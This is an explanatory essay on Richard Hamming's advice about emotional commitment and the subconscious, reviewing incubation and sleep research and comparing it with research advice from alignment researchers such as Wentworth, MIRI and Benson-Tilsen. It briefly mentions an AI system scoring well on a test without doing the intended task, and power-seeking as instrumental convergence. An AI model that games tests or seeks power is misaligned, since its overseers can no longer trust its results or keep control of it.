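# Richard Hamming's advice on emotional commitment and the subconscious, applied to AI alignment research

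## What did Hamming say about commitment and the subconscious?

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician and early computer scientist. At the end of the Second World War he ran the computing machines at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He then spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. There he invented error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that a machine can find and repair errors. In 1968 he won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and from 1976 he taught at the Naval Postgraduate School.

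Hamming gave his widely read talk *You And Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) to about 200 people at Bell Communications Research in New Jersey on March 7, 1986. He asked why so few scientists do work that lasts. The question had occupied him since Los Alamos, where he saw Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe up close and envied them. He later read biographies and asked successful colleagues how they had come to do what they did. His answers covered luck, courage, hard work and the choice of problem. He also said that great scientists commit themselves emotionally to a problem, and that this commitment gets their subconscious working on it.

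AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A system fails at this when, for instance, it finds a way to score well on a test without doing the intended task. Hamming's talk is about science in general, but some alignment researchers recommend work habits similar to those he described.

### The argument from commitment to the subconscious

Hamming used "emotional commitment" to mean caring about a problem enough to keep thinking about it day after day. He said that most great scientists are completely committed to their problem, and that people who lack that commitment seldom produce outstanding work. He considered commitment "apparently" necessary but not sufficient.

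Hamming said that everybody who studies creativity eventually concludes that it comes from the subconscious, because new ideas seem simply to appear. Little is known for certain about the subconscious, he said, but it also produces dreams, which largely rework the day's events. He argued that if someone is immersed in one topic day after day, their subconscious has nothing else to work on, and one morning or afternoon the answer is there. He said the subconscious "goofs off on other things" in people who lack this commitment.

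Hamming therefore advised researchers with a really important problem to let nothing else take the center of their attention: "Keep your subconscious starved so it has to work on your problem." They could then sleep peacefully and have the answer in the morning, "free." This advice applies in the evening as well as during the working day. Later in the talk, Hamming compared committed people of modest ability with very talented people who work during the day, go home to other things, and come back the next morning. He said the talented ones turn out plenty of good work, but he did not expect first-class work from them.

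Hamming's argument is weak where it moves from dreams to solutions. Dreams may show that the sleeping mind reuses the day's material, but not that it solves problems with it. Hamming cited no study to support this, although psychologists have run experiments on a related effect, incubation, in which people solve a problem more often after a period away from it. Emotion also plays a smaller part in the argument than the phrase "emotional commitment" suggests. On Hamming's account, the subconscious needs a day filled with one subject, and a student frightened of an exam may fill the day as completely as someone who loves the material. Caring matters mainly because few people could keep up that concentration for years without it.

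### The 1993 version and Buffon's needle

Hamming gave versions of the talk from at least 1979 until the mid-1990s. *You and your research*, a shorter written version from 1993, keeps the claim about commitment but leaves out the subconscious. Hamming argues there that commitment helps because it keeps a person thinking about the problem "morning, noon and night," which tends to beat mere ability. His example was perhaps the ablest mathematician he had watched up close, who seldom seemed to care deeply about the problem he was working on. The mathematician did a lot of first-class work, but Hamming judged that it fell short of the highest quality. The 1993 claim is easier to accept than the 1986 one, since it requires only that more hours of thought lead to better results.

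Hamming illustrated the point with Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century probability puzzle. A needle of length L falls at random on a floor ruled with parallel lines a distance d apart. If L is no greater than d, the chance that the needle lands across a line is 2L/(πd). At Los Alamos, after the war, Hamming asked himself which of these conditions the result needed.

The needle can be bent if we count its crossings instead of checking only whether it crosses a line. A bent needle is a chain of short straight pieces, each of which adds its own expected number of crossings, and the total depends only on the needle's overall length. The lines can also be curved or unevenly spaced. The expected number of crossings is N = 2LD/π, where L is the needle's length and D is the average density of the lines, measured as length of line per unit of area. For parallel lines spaced d apart, D is 1/d, which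 gives the original formula.

Some years later, metallurgists at Bell Labs asked Hamming how to measure the amount of grain boundary, the border between the small crystals that make up a metal, in microscope photographs. He told them to lay a line of fixed length on the picture at random and count the crossings. Solving the formula for density gives D = πN/(2L), where N is the average number of crossings and L is the length of the line. If a one-millimeter line crosses 20 boundaries on average, each square millimeter of the picture holds about 31 millimeters of boundary.

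Hamming did not consider the result great, but he offered it as an illustration of preparation and emotional involvement. It illustrates preparation much better. He had never heard of the metallurgists' problem when he was thinking about needles, so his subconscious could not have been working on it, and nothing in the story suggests that he kept other matters out of his mind in the years between. He had understood a puzzle more thoroughly than he needed to, and then people who could use what he had learned came to him. Much the same is true of another of his favorite examples, in which Einstein, at 12 or 14, wondered what a light wave would look like to someone traveling alongside it. Hamming saw that question as preparation for special relativity, which came years later.

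### Tolerance of ambiguity

Just before the passage on commitment in his 1986 talk, Hamming said that great scientists tolerate ambiguity well, a trait whose importance had taken him a while to notice. They believe a theory enough to go ahead with it but doubt it enough to notice its flaws. In the 1997 book chapter *You and Your Research*, he extended the point to researchers' own organizations and fields, which they should believe are the best there are but can still be much improved. He added that he had no idea how to teach this.

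Hamming used Darwin as an example, saying that Darwin found he had to write down every piece of evidence against his beliefs because otherwise it would disappear from his mind. This closely matches Darwin's autobiography, in which he describes a "golden rule" of always noting immediately any fact or thought that went against his general results, because he had found that he forgot these more easily than favorable ones.

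This trait is closer to what may be called living with confusion than the passage on the subconscious is. Living with confusion means keeping an unresolved question open and returning to it, instead of settling for an early answer or dropping it. Darwin did this by writing down each awkward fact in a notebook. His habit also points to a danger in relying on unattended thought, because he had learned that his mind, left to itself, discarded the facts he most needed to explain. A researcher who gives the subconscious only one problem to work on may still be giving it a version that leaves out the facts that don't fit.

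Hamming loosely connected the two traits. He said that great contributions often come from explaining what doesn't fit a theory and rarely from adding another decimal place, and that "it comes down to an emotional commitment." He may have meant that only people who care will keep thinking about a small discrepancy, but he did not say so explicitly.

### Which problems deserve the commitment?

Hamming recommended devotion only to important problems. At Bell Labs he began eating lunch with the chemists and asked them what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs working on things they thought unimportant, and after that he had to find another table. In the fall one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming that he had thought about the remark all summer. McCall had not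 changed his research, but he considered the exercise well worthwhile. Readers now know the challenge as the Hamming question: what are the most important problems in your field, and if you are not working on them, why not?

Hamming called a problem important only if it had an "attack", his word for a workable way to approach it, no matter how valuable a solution would be. Anyone who achieved time travel, teleportation or antigravity could count on a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, and Hamming thought this was right because they had no attack.

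Several of his other recommendations also pull against single-mindedness:

- Great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in view and wait for an attack on any of them. When a new idea bears on one, they drop everything else and pursue it.
- People who work with the office door closed get more done today and tomorrow, but ten years later they tend to be working on slightly the wrong things. Those who leave it open put up with interruptions and pick up clues about what matters.
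- A researcher should make a significant shift of field about every seven years. Hamming himself stopped reading papers on error-correcting codes once the subject was well launched, to force himself into something new.

*Ten Simple Rules for Doing Your Best Research, According to Hamming* (Erren, Cullen and colleagues, 2007) condenses the talk for a scientific journal. Its ninth rule is to starve the subconscious of everything but the problem, and its tenth is to leave the office door open. Erren and colleagues thought the tenth might be the key to all the others.

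Hamming used Einstein to warn against persisting too long. Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory of physics and died in a hospital still working on it, without significant results. In the 1993 version, Hamming concluded that Einstein had either attacked the problem too early or chosen the wrong one. He wrote that giving up too soon is an error, but that persisting without ever getting results is also an error, and quite a common one. Slides for his course at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Learning to Learn* (2003), give the same case as "the classic example" of a problem that one must be willing to drop.

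Most of this advice fits with admitting only one problem to the center of attention, if one spreads it over a career. Researchers could carry a list of problems for years without giving any of them full attention, turn to a single one when they see a way to attack it, and move to a neighboring field when they run out of ideas. Starving the subconscious would then apply only while they work on that single problem. Hamming never set out such a sequence, but his remark about dropping everything when a relevant idea turns up supports it. The open door is harder to reconcile with this, because interruptions fill the mind with other matters, though perhaps a researcher can answer a colleague's question without dwelling on it afterward.

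Einstein's case is harder to explain, because he followed the rule. He cared about one problem and stayed with it to the end. The rule includes no criterion for stopping, and a researcher who shuts out every other subject may also miss evidence that the problem has no attack. Hamming admitted that he could not say how long to persist, and wrote that you were stubborn if you turn out to be wrong and strong-willed if you turn out to be right.

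Elsewhere he loosened the rule. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Hamming describes creative work as a series of stages, beginning with a dim recognition of the problem. Next is a period of refinement, which one should not hurry, because putting the problem into conventional form too quickly yields only the conventional solution. This stage requires deep emotional involvement. A further extract on Quotewise describes a long period of intense thinking that follows, leading either to a solution or to temporary abandonment of the problem. "The monomaniacal pursuit often does not work," Hamming writes, and dropping the idea for a time sometimes seems essential for the subconscious to find a new approach. Jethro's Braindump, a reader's notes on Hamming's 1997 book, also lists temporary abandonment as a common phase of creative work.

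In the 1986 talk, the subconscious finds the answer because nothing else occupies the researcher's mind. In the later account, it finds a new approach after the researcher has put the problem down. Both begin with hard, absorbed work, but for someone who has been stuck for a month, following the talk would mean staying focused on the problem, while following the later account would mean setting it aside.

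### How good is the evidence?

Hamming drew on people he had known, biographies he had read and reflection on his own career. He deliberately studied successes because he thought there were far more ways to be wrong than to be right, so studying successes was "more efficient" and taught people how to succeed instead of how to fail. *Ten Simple Rules for Lifelong Learning, According to Hamming* (Erren, Slanger and colleagues, 2015) quotes this reasoning from his 1997 book.

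That is a sensible way to collect ideas about method but a poor way to test them. Suppose nine in ten great scientists were deeply committed to their problem. To learn whether commitment mattered, we would also need to know how many forgotten scientists were just as committed. If that was also nine in ten, commitment made no difference. Hamming did describe a few less successful people, such as the able mathematician who did not care, and friends at Bell Labs who worked at least as hard as he did but achieved less. But he judged both their commitment and the quality of their work himself, usually after he knew how their careers had gone.

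Success may also lead to commitment, since it is easier to love a problem when you are making progress on it. Hamming said that a first success gave his colleague Albert Clogston confidence and courage, and that a steady stream of good ideas followed. Hamming conceded that he had found only a correlation between working with the door open and doing important work, and the same caution applies to commitment.

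When Hamming asked people who had done great work whether it was worth the effort, they said it was. He acknowledged that this sample was biased because he had never dared to ask people who had not done great work, but he still believed the struggle was worthwhile.

Hamming's historical examples also need some care. He quoted Newton as saying that others would get similar results if they thought as hard as he did. Gwern, who annotated a web edition of the talk, could find no original for the remark and considers it apocryphal. The closest match is an account from 1760, in which Newton says that he kept a subject constantly before him until he slowly came to understand it. This resembles Hamming's advice, but in the same account Newton sets aside his most intricate research whenever he has other business, and later resumes where he stopped. Hamming knew that recollection can be unreliable.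 In the extracts collected in *Random Notes from R. W. Hamming, Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, he remarks that no two reports of wartime Los Alamos seem to agree.

The claim about the subconscious has the least evidence. Hamming could see whether a colleague seemed to care about a problem, but nobody could observe a colleague's subconscious. Stories of sudden insight also have the same bias as his sample of scientists, because people remember the morning they woke up with the answer and have little reason to remember the many mornings they did not.

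## Does the mind keep working on a problem when attention is elsewhere?

Mathematicians held views like Hamming's long before his talk. In a 1908 lecture, Henri Poincaré described working hard on a new class of functions, then forgetting his mathematics while traveling on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He thought his mind had probably kept working without his awareness, though he considered that the rest might simply have refreshed him. He also said that unconscious work is fruitful only if conscious work comes before and after it.

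In *The Art of Thought* (1926), the English social psychologist Graham Wallas divided creative work into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination (when the idea arrives) and verification. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard kept much the same scheme in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), drawing on Poincaré's story and on what other mathematicians reported about their work.

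Poincaré's story fits only part of Hamming's advice. Poincaré had immersed himself in the problem, but the idea came on an outing that had taken his mind off it. Hamming's advice combines three claims that each need separate evidence: immersion in a problem helps, a break from it afterward helps, and keeping other interests out of one's mind helps.

### Four explanations of incubation

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might solve a problem more often after a break. Hamming had only one of these in mind, which is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously.

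| Explanation | What happens during the break | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | The mind keeps working on the problem without the person's awareness | A break helps even people who had no time to get stuck and who never think about the problem during it |
| Forgetting | A wrong approach fades from memory | A break helps most when people have fixed on a misleading idea |
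| Brief returns | People think about the problem for a moment now and then, and do not remember doing so | A break helps less when a demanding task takes up all their attention |
| Readiness for cues | The unsolved problem stays easy to recall, so people notice anything relevant to it | A break helps most when the surroundings contain useful hints |

The review *Creativity* adds relaxation as an explanation: a rested person does better on the next attempt. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they have different practical implications. If breaks work because people notice cues, a researcher who shuts out other subjects will come across fewer cues, and Hamming's advice to work with the office door open is better than his advice to keep the subconscious starved of other problems.

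Laboratory evidence supports forgetting as an explanation for why breaks help. Around 1990, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people word puzzles with misleading clues and found that a break helped them get past the clues.

The case for unconscious work depends largely on an experimental design called immediate incubation. In most experiments, people work on a problem, take a break and try again. In immediate incubation, they learn what the problem is and go straight to an unrelated task, so they have no failed approach to forget. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) reviews such experiments, including some from Gilhooly's own laboratory in which people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. He concluded that unconscious work explains the results better than either forgetting or briefly returning to the problem consciously. This supports Hamming's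 mechanism, although thinking of uses for objects has little in common with the problems Hamming was talking about.

### Do breaks help?

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 studies and found an average benefit of d = 0.32 from taking a break. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means that a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks made no difference. The benefit was about twice as large (0.65) for tasks with many acceptable answers, and smaller for puzzles with a single solution.

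A newer meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), combined 195 results from 52 studies and found a similar effect, d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). Breaks therefore seem to help modestly on average, which fits Hamming's later remarks about dropping a problem for a time better than it fits his 1986 talk.

Averages like these can be too high if studies that find no effect stay unpublished. That appears to have happened in research on a bolder claim about the unconscious. From 2004, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that people choose better among complicated options after a distraction than after careful thought, because unconscious thought can handle far more information. In six of their experiments combined, 62% of people picked the best option after a distraction and 31% after deliberating.

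*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating, under the conditions that supporters of the idea had identified as most favorable to it. The study showed 399 psychology students 12 properties of each of four cars or apartments, for 2.5 seconds per property. The best option had nine desirable properties and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after thinking about it and another after three minutes of searching for words in a grid of letters. They chose correctly 61.9% of the time after the word search and 58.2% after deliberating, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the Bayes factor, the results were almost eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as if the supporters' prediction was right.

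Nieuwenstein and colleagues also pooled 61 published comparisons. Distraction had a small average advantage of 0.15, which fell to 0.018 after they corrected for results that seemed to be missing from the literature. Only small studies found significant advantages for distraction. Nieuwenstein and colleagues favor the explanation that people make up their minds while still reading about the options. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average.

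These results are strong evidence against the claim that the unconscious mind makes better decisions than deliberate thought. They are weaker evidence against incubation, because the students were not stuck and did not need a new idea.

### Does sleep solve problems?

*Sleep inspires insight* (Wagner, Gais and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on Hamming's idea that the answer can arrive overnight. It used the number reduction task, in which people apply simple rules to a string of digits and reach a final answer after seven steps. They weren't told that the second step always gives the same digit as the last, so anyone who noticed could skip most of the work. After some training, people spent eight hours asleep, awake at night or awake during the day. More than twice as many discovered the shortcut after sleep as after staying awake. *Insights into sleep's role for insight*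 (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes the effect as a tripling of a base rate of about 20%.

Later studies have given mixed results:

- A 2023 experiment, *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, used the same task. Four people (18%) found the rule after sleeping in silence and nobody did after staying awake, but with so few successes the difference could be chance (p = 0.09, one-tailed).
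- Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, asked 77 people to solve puzzles and work out how conjuring tricks were done. Some had a three-hour gap between sessions, which they spent asleep or awake. Sleep affected neither the number of solutions nor the number that came with a feeling of sudden insight.
- Beijamini, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem, Sleep Increases the Chance*, found that people who napped were almost twice as likely to get past a difficult point in a video game, but they compared only 14 nappers with 15 people who stayed awake.
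- *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* tested problems without a clear goal or method, which are closer to research than the other tasks are. A nap improved neither the quality nor the creativity of people's solutions.

Sleep stage might explain some of the disagreement, but the evidence on it also conflicts. Lacaux and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, let people rest between two sessions of the number reduction task. Of those who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the shortcut, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached the deeper stage N2. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, used the same nap procedure with a different task and published their predictions in advance. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and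 partway through, the color of the dots began to indicate the answer. The color rule was discovered by 86% of those who reached N2, 64% of those who reached only N1, and 56% of those who stayed awake. Only the difference between N2 and staying awake was statistically significant. Neither team could assign people to a sleep stage at random, so those who slept more deeply may have differed in other ways.

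Experiments with hidden rules also leave out an important part of Hamming's story, the researchers' long struggle with a known problem. The participants did not know there was anything to discover.

Sanders, Osburn and Paller came closer to that situation in *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (2019). In the evening, 57 people tried puzzles for two minutes each, with a different sound playing during each one, until they had failed to solve six. While they slept at home, a device detected slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, and quietly played the sounds of three of the unsolved puzzles. In the morning they had four minutes to try each unsolved puzzle again. Over two such nights, they solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose sounds had played during sleep and 20.5% of the others.

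This is the best experimental evidence here for Hamming's idea, because the sounds changed what happened during sleep and people did better on the puzzles paired with them. But Sanders and colleagues had no night without sounds for comparison, so the sounds may have helped with some puzzles partly at the expense of others. A later study, *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021), found that sleep itself helped people solve a video game problem but that replaying cues during sleep added nothing.

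People in these studies did not usually wake up with the answer either. In the puzzle experiment, solutions came at an even rate throughout the four minutes of morning work. Lacaux's participants found the shortcut after 94 further trials on average, whether or not they had slept. If sleep helped, it seems to have left people better prepared to find the answer when they resumed work.

*Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people, nearly all of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows that they are dreaming. Each night the participants went to bed with four unsolved puzzles, and the experimenters played the sounds paired with two of them during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The sounds reliably made people dream about the matching puzzles. Solving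 improved among participants who dreamed more about the puzzles after hearing the sounds, but the team had not planned this analysis beforehand, so the result needs repeating. Participants were also told to keep working on a puzzle if they heard its sound in a dream, and to sniff to signal that they were doing so. Any progress made that way came from deliberate effort during sleep, not from the subconscious working unattended.

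### When physicists and writers get their ideas

In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) studied real work rather than laboratory tasks, which take minutes or hours and have answers somebody already knows. Every night for one or two weeks, 72 physicists and 113 professional writers described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. An idea counted as the product of mind wandering only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the problem.

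About one idea in five met that definition in both of the study's samples. When people were stuck on a problem, mind wandering produced 26% of their ideas about it in the first sample and 20% in the second, compared with 14% and 9% when they were making steady progress. Participants rated the ideas from mind wandering no better or worse than their other ideas, both on the day and three or six months later.

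The physicists and writers judged their own ideas, and by evening they may have misremembered what they had been thinking about. As Gable and colleagues acknowledge, people spend much of the day away from work, so an hour of mind wandering could produce fewer ideas than an hour of work. The reports also don't show whether unconscious work produced the ideas, because someone who gets an idea while paying a bill may instead have forgotten a bad approach or noticed a useful cue. Sudden insights also deserve some caution, because "aha" ideas were rated more creative and important than others at first, but their ratings fell further by the follow-up.

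About four in five of the good ideas in these reports came while people were doing some kind of work or thinking about the problem, so the reports do not support Hamming if he meant that good ideas typically come when attention is elsewhere. They do support him on the value of leaving some room for ideas that come at other times, particularly for a researcher who is stuck.

### Do immersion and the exclusion of other interests help?

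There is reasonable evidence that a break helps more when people have already worked on the problem. Sio and Ormerod found larger effects when people had spent longer on the problem before the break. Wagner and colleagues found that sleep did not increase insight unless people had trained on the task beforehand. But the immediate incubation experiments show benefits after almost no preparation, at least when people are listing uses for objects. Preparation in all these studies lasted minutes or hours, so they suggest that some effort beforehand helps, but not that a researcher needs to think about the problem every evening for years.

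Hamming's stronger demand is to starve the subconscious of other matters. If those matters draw it away from the problem, an empty break should help more than one filled with another task. The evidence is mixed. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit, as Hamming would expect, though such tasks could also do this by keeping people from briefly and consciously returning to the problem. But light tasks helped more than rest on word puzzles. In a 2012 experiment, Benjamin Baird and colleagues likewise found that an undemanding task during the break helped more than a demanding task, rest or no break. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that some later studies failed to replicate this result. In the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, the mental load of the break made no difference.

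Light tasks may sometimes help because they leave room for mind wandering. In *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025) had people write two short stories with a ten-minute activity in between, such as meditation or an easy or hard attention task. People whose minds wandered more during the activity improved more on their second story. This is a correlation found in story writing, but it gives no reason to think that a mind needs to stay on one subject.

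The closest thing to support for Hamming's advice is a possible explanation for why some sleep experiments found no benefit. Konkoly and colleagues point out that these experiments often gave people ten or more problems, which may have interfered with one another. If so, a person might do better to go to bed with one unsolved problem than with ten, though none of those studies compared the two. Interference would also be a reason not to take Hamming's whole list of important problems to bed. Because the explanation concerns competition between unsolved puzzles, it is little evidence about whether an evening with friends or an interest in music interferes.

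These experiments tested breaks of minutes, hours or a single night, and none asked people to give up their other interests. Hamming was talking about problems that researchers work on for months or years and that may have no solution. The effect of a break could be larger over such a period, because researchers have more time to forget a wrong approach and come across useful cues, or it could be negligible compared with everything else that affects a career. A direct test would have to randomly assign researchers to keep or drop their other interests for many months, and few would agree to take part.

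## What do alignment researchers advise about living with confusion?

Several alignment researchers advise newcomers to keep thinking about what they do not understand, sometimes for years. Their reason differs from Hamming's. They think the field has not yet found good ways to frame its problems, so a newcomer who accepts the existing ones may do careful work on the wrong question.

### Why confusion matters in a young field

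John Wentworth, an independent researcher, makes this argument in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He calls alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share a way of framing its problems. He writes that "we are fundamentally confused" about agency, the capacity to pursue goals, and he considers finding the right frames a central part of the job. For comparison, he quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because there was no common body of belief to take for granted.

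In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth writes that alignment researchers are fundamentally confused, by which he means that they do not know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but he does not expect those answers to hold for new kinds of AI system. People who launch satellites, by contrast, know the main subproblems and have good reason to think their framing will also suit the next mission. His examples of open questions in alignment include whether an E. coli bacterium is an agent, what kind of thing human values are, and how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another.

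This reason for living with confusion doesn't depend on a theory of the subconscious. If the standard framing of a problem is wrong, settling on it early wastes all the work that follows. But it doesn't follow that long thought is the best way out of the confusion. Newton's work on optics gave the field the common ground that Kuhn says it had lacked, and Newton relied heavily on experiments with prisms.

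### What Wentworth takes from Hamming

Wentworth quotes Hamming's story about the chemists' lunch table and recommends the Hamming question as a first exercise. He thinks the most common mistake among people entering the field is to have no idea what its main bottlenecks are or how their own work would help. Once people have named the most important problems, Wentworth asks "How are you going to solve them?", whereas Hamming asked only why they were not working on them. Someone who is confused may have no answer to Wentworth's question, and he accepts that there are other ways into the field.

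In March 2022 Wentworth expanded the exercise in *Research Hamming Questions*. Readers set a timer for at least two minutes per prompt and write down their answers. Some prompts ask what a perfected version of the field would have achieved, what the field cannot yet measure, or which central concept still lacks a good definition. Two bear directly on confusion:

- **Framing.** Where are people trying desperate ideas and getting unhelpful results? Wentworth takes this as a sign that they may have stated the problem in the wrong language. Every hypothesis they can express in that language could be false, so more effort within it will not help.
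- **Incompatible assumptions.** Where do several models seem to contradict one another, or one model seem impossible, although they match reality well? Wentworth suggests looking for a hidden false assumption, especially in the argument that the models conflict.

A reader, apparently Alex Turner since the answers describe his research, worked through the list in a comment. For the prompt on incompatible assumptions, he used his own theorems on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as power. The theorems held only in environments with a rather precise symmetry, which seemed odd to him. He later decided that he had focused on the wrong details, and he developed a theory that did not need the symmetry. He made this discovery before he saw the prompt, so it is an example of the kind of clue Wentworth has in mind, but not evidence that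 the exercise produces insights.

Another prompt is named after pica, a condition in which people who lack a nutrient crave something that does not contain it, such as ice. Wentworth asks where researchers pursue work that only looks as if it addresses the main problems. Later in 2022 he said outright that by far the most common mistake he saw among people who call themselves alignment researchers was looking for clever ways to avoid the hard parts, usually by proposing to leave them to a future AI system. Emotional commitment could matter here for a simpler reason than Hamming's, since someone who does not enjoy the hard parts will probably keep drifting toward easier ones.

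Wentworth does not seem to have adopted Hamming's advice about the subconscious. None of his posts discussed here mentions it or recommends keeping other subjects out of mind. The closest he comes is a remark that Raemon, who works on the team that runs the forum LessWrong, reports in *slack gives you space to notice reflect on subtle things*. Raemon had been listing the problems caused by having no slack, or spare capacity, and Wentworth replied that slack interested him because it gives people space to notice subtle things and think about them. He and Hamming would both clear away other demands, but Wentworth wanted the space for conscious attention.

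He also values breadth more than Hamming's rule allows. He says he has gained insight into agency from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he advises newcomers to use any knowledge they have that others in the field lack. A researcher could learn those subjects first and shut them out later, but that would make it harder to notice when one of them is useful.

### Following curiosity

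MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* is advice for small local research groups. The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, wrote it, and the researcher Abram Demski posted it. Its first part has the same title as Hamming's talk, "You and your research", but does not mention him. MIRI suggests four steps:

1. List your questions, concentrating on what you do not know how to do or feel confused about. If you can think of none, assume that you can solve the whole problem and describe the solution until you get stuck.
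2. Choose the question that feels most interesting, and keep the others in view.
3. Clarify it. Write down everything you think you know and do not know, without worrying at first about whether it is true or even meaningful. Then turn it into claims that are definitely true or false.
4. Keep clarifying, by looking for the simplest cases that still confuse you and working through them.

These steps give confused people something to do in the next hour, which Hamming's advice does not. MIRI also differs from Hamming on what to work on. It advises readers to ask "What are my questions in this field?" and warns against trying to work out top-down what the field needs. It encourages sidetracks, including mathematical questions that seem irrelevant, because they build ability and may turn out to matter. Hamming would have objected that an interesting question can be unimportant, though his work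 on Buffon's needle fits MIRI's approach better than it fits his own advice.

The guide is mostly about how to spend an afternoon on research. MIRI argues that if you cannot make progress in five minutes, you cannot make it in a million years, and it proposes 45-minute discussions with regular breaks. The guide does not explain how to stay with one confusion for a decade, but it does offer a safeguard that people working alone lack. One person explains a half-formed idea while another restates it, asks what it implies and looks for the intuition behind it. The listener criticizes the idea only once it is clear.

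### Dwelling in questions and breaking the answers

In November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt and had worked on alignment for about a decade, advised researchers to "dwell in the fundamental questions of alignment for however long it takes." This is the advice closest to Hamming's in its demand for persistence. Benson-Tilsen considers alignment probably harder than anything humanity has ever done and thinks nobody is close to knowing how to solve it. He says researchers will have to question things that do not look like questions, such as what truth is or what a concept is. He advises them to ask these questions early, treat their answers as provisional and keep returning to them, because a wrong assumption hides a whole area of investigation for as long as researchers hold it.

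Benson-Tilsen also tells them to "plant questions" and tend to them. His stated purpose is to gather data, because a person who keeps a question in mind will notice things that bear on it. That resembles readiness for cues, one of the explanations of incubation, more than unconscious work. At least one other alignment researcher has described an experience closer to Hamming's. He fills his head with relevant information, stops reasoning about it explicitly, and later has insights without warning. Like Poincaré, he considers explicit reasoning essential both before and after. His report is subject to the same doubts as Poincaré's, since he cannot observe what happened in between.

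Benson-Tilsen includes trying hard to prove yourself wrong as part of dwelling on a question. His main exercise is the Builder/Breaker game, in which a researcher proposes a design for a safe and useful AI system and then looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work. He suggests doing this five or ten times as often as you otherwise would. He advises beginners to work mostly on breaking complete proposals, because someone who studies a single component can miss that the difficulty has only moved to another one. After a proposal fails, he suggests making a sweeping generalization, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then trying to refute that too.

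The game corrects some errors without an experiment, but the same person often both invents the proposal and judges whether it has failed. A mistaken generalization could also rule out a good approach. Benson-Tilsen concedes that far-reaching claims are more likely to be wrong, but says the point is to have hypotheses at all.

Turner described a similar routine in *How I do research* (2019). He stared at a problem on his own, ignoring existing work as much as he could, and asked what was confusing about it and what a solution would look like. When he had an idea, he broke it, worked out why it broke and started again. He warned that formalizing a thought too early produces only "useless mathy sludge." Hamming gave much the same warning in his later account of creative work.

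Turner's independence had risks. He wrote that he had concluded almost instantly, without looking at the philosophical literature, that responsibility for outcomes has no simple core, and that he was right to do so. This is hardly an example of living with confusion. Wentworth quotes another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, as saying that people who try to go in a direction nobody has tried usually take the most obvious one, which everybody has tried.

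In 2019, Turner's example of a problem worth staring at was low impact, or how to build an AI system that avoids large side effects. If the 2022 comment is his, by then he thought measuring impact was doomed, at least within the current paradigm, and had almost stopped working on it.

### The case for quick experiments

A researcher who thinks alone for a long time may not discover a mistake. Alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2022) for newcomers who read a few papers, form an ambitious hypothesis and spend months on a detailed plan, only to find that its components do not work. Chan advises testing ideas early because beginners' ideas are often bad, published claims are often misleading, and algorithms can depend on details that papers leave out. A concrete example also exposes misunderstandings that two people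 could otherwise miss when discussing an idea.

Chan illustrates this with his own mistakes. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on tree-structured neural networks, which he was sure suited language. He thinks small tests would have shown him much sooner that they did not. On another project he lost several months to Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty. An engineer later found that many of the algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan blames such delays partly on the false feeling that good ideas are scarce, which makes people cling to the one they have. Researchers who are emotionally committed to an idea are especially prone to this, although Hamming recommended commitment to a problem, not to a particular solution.

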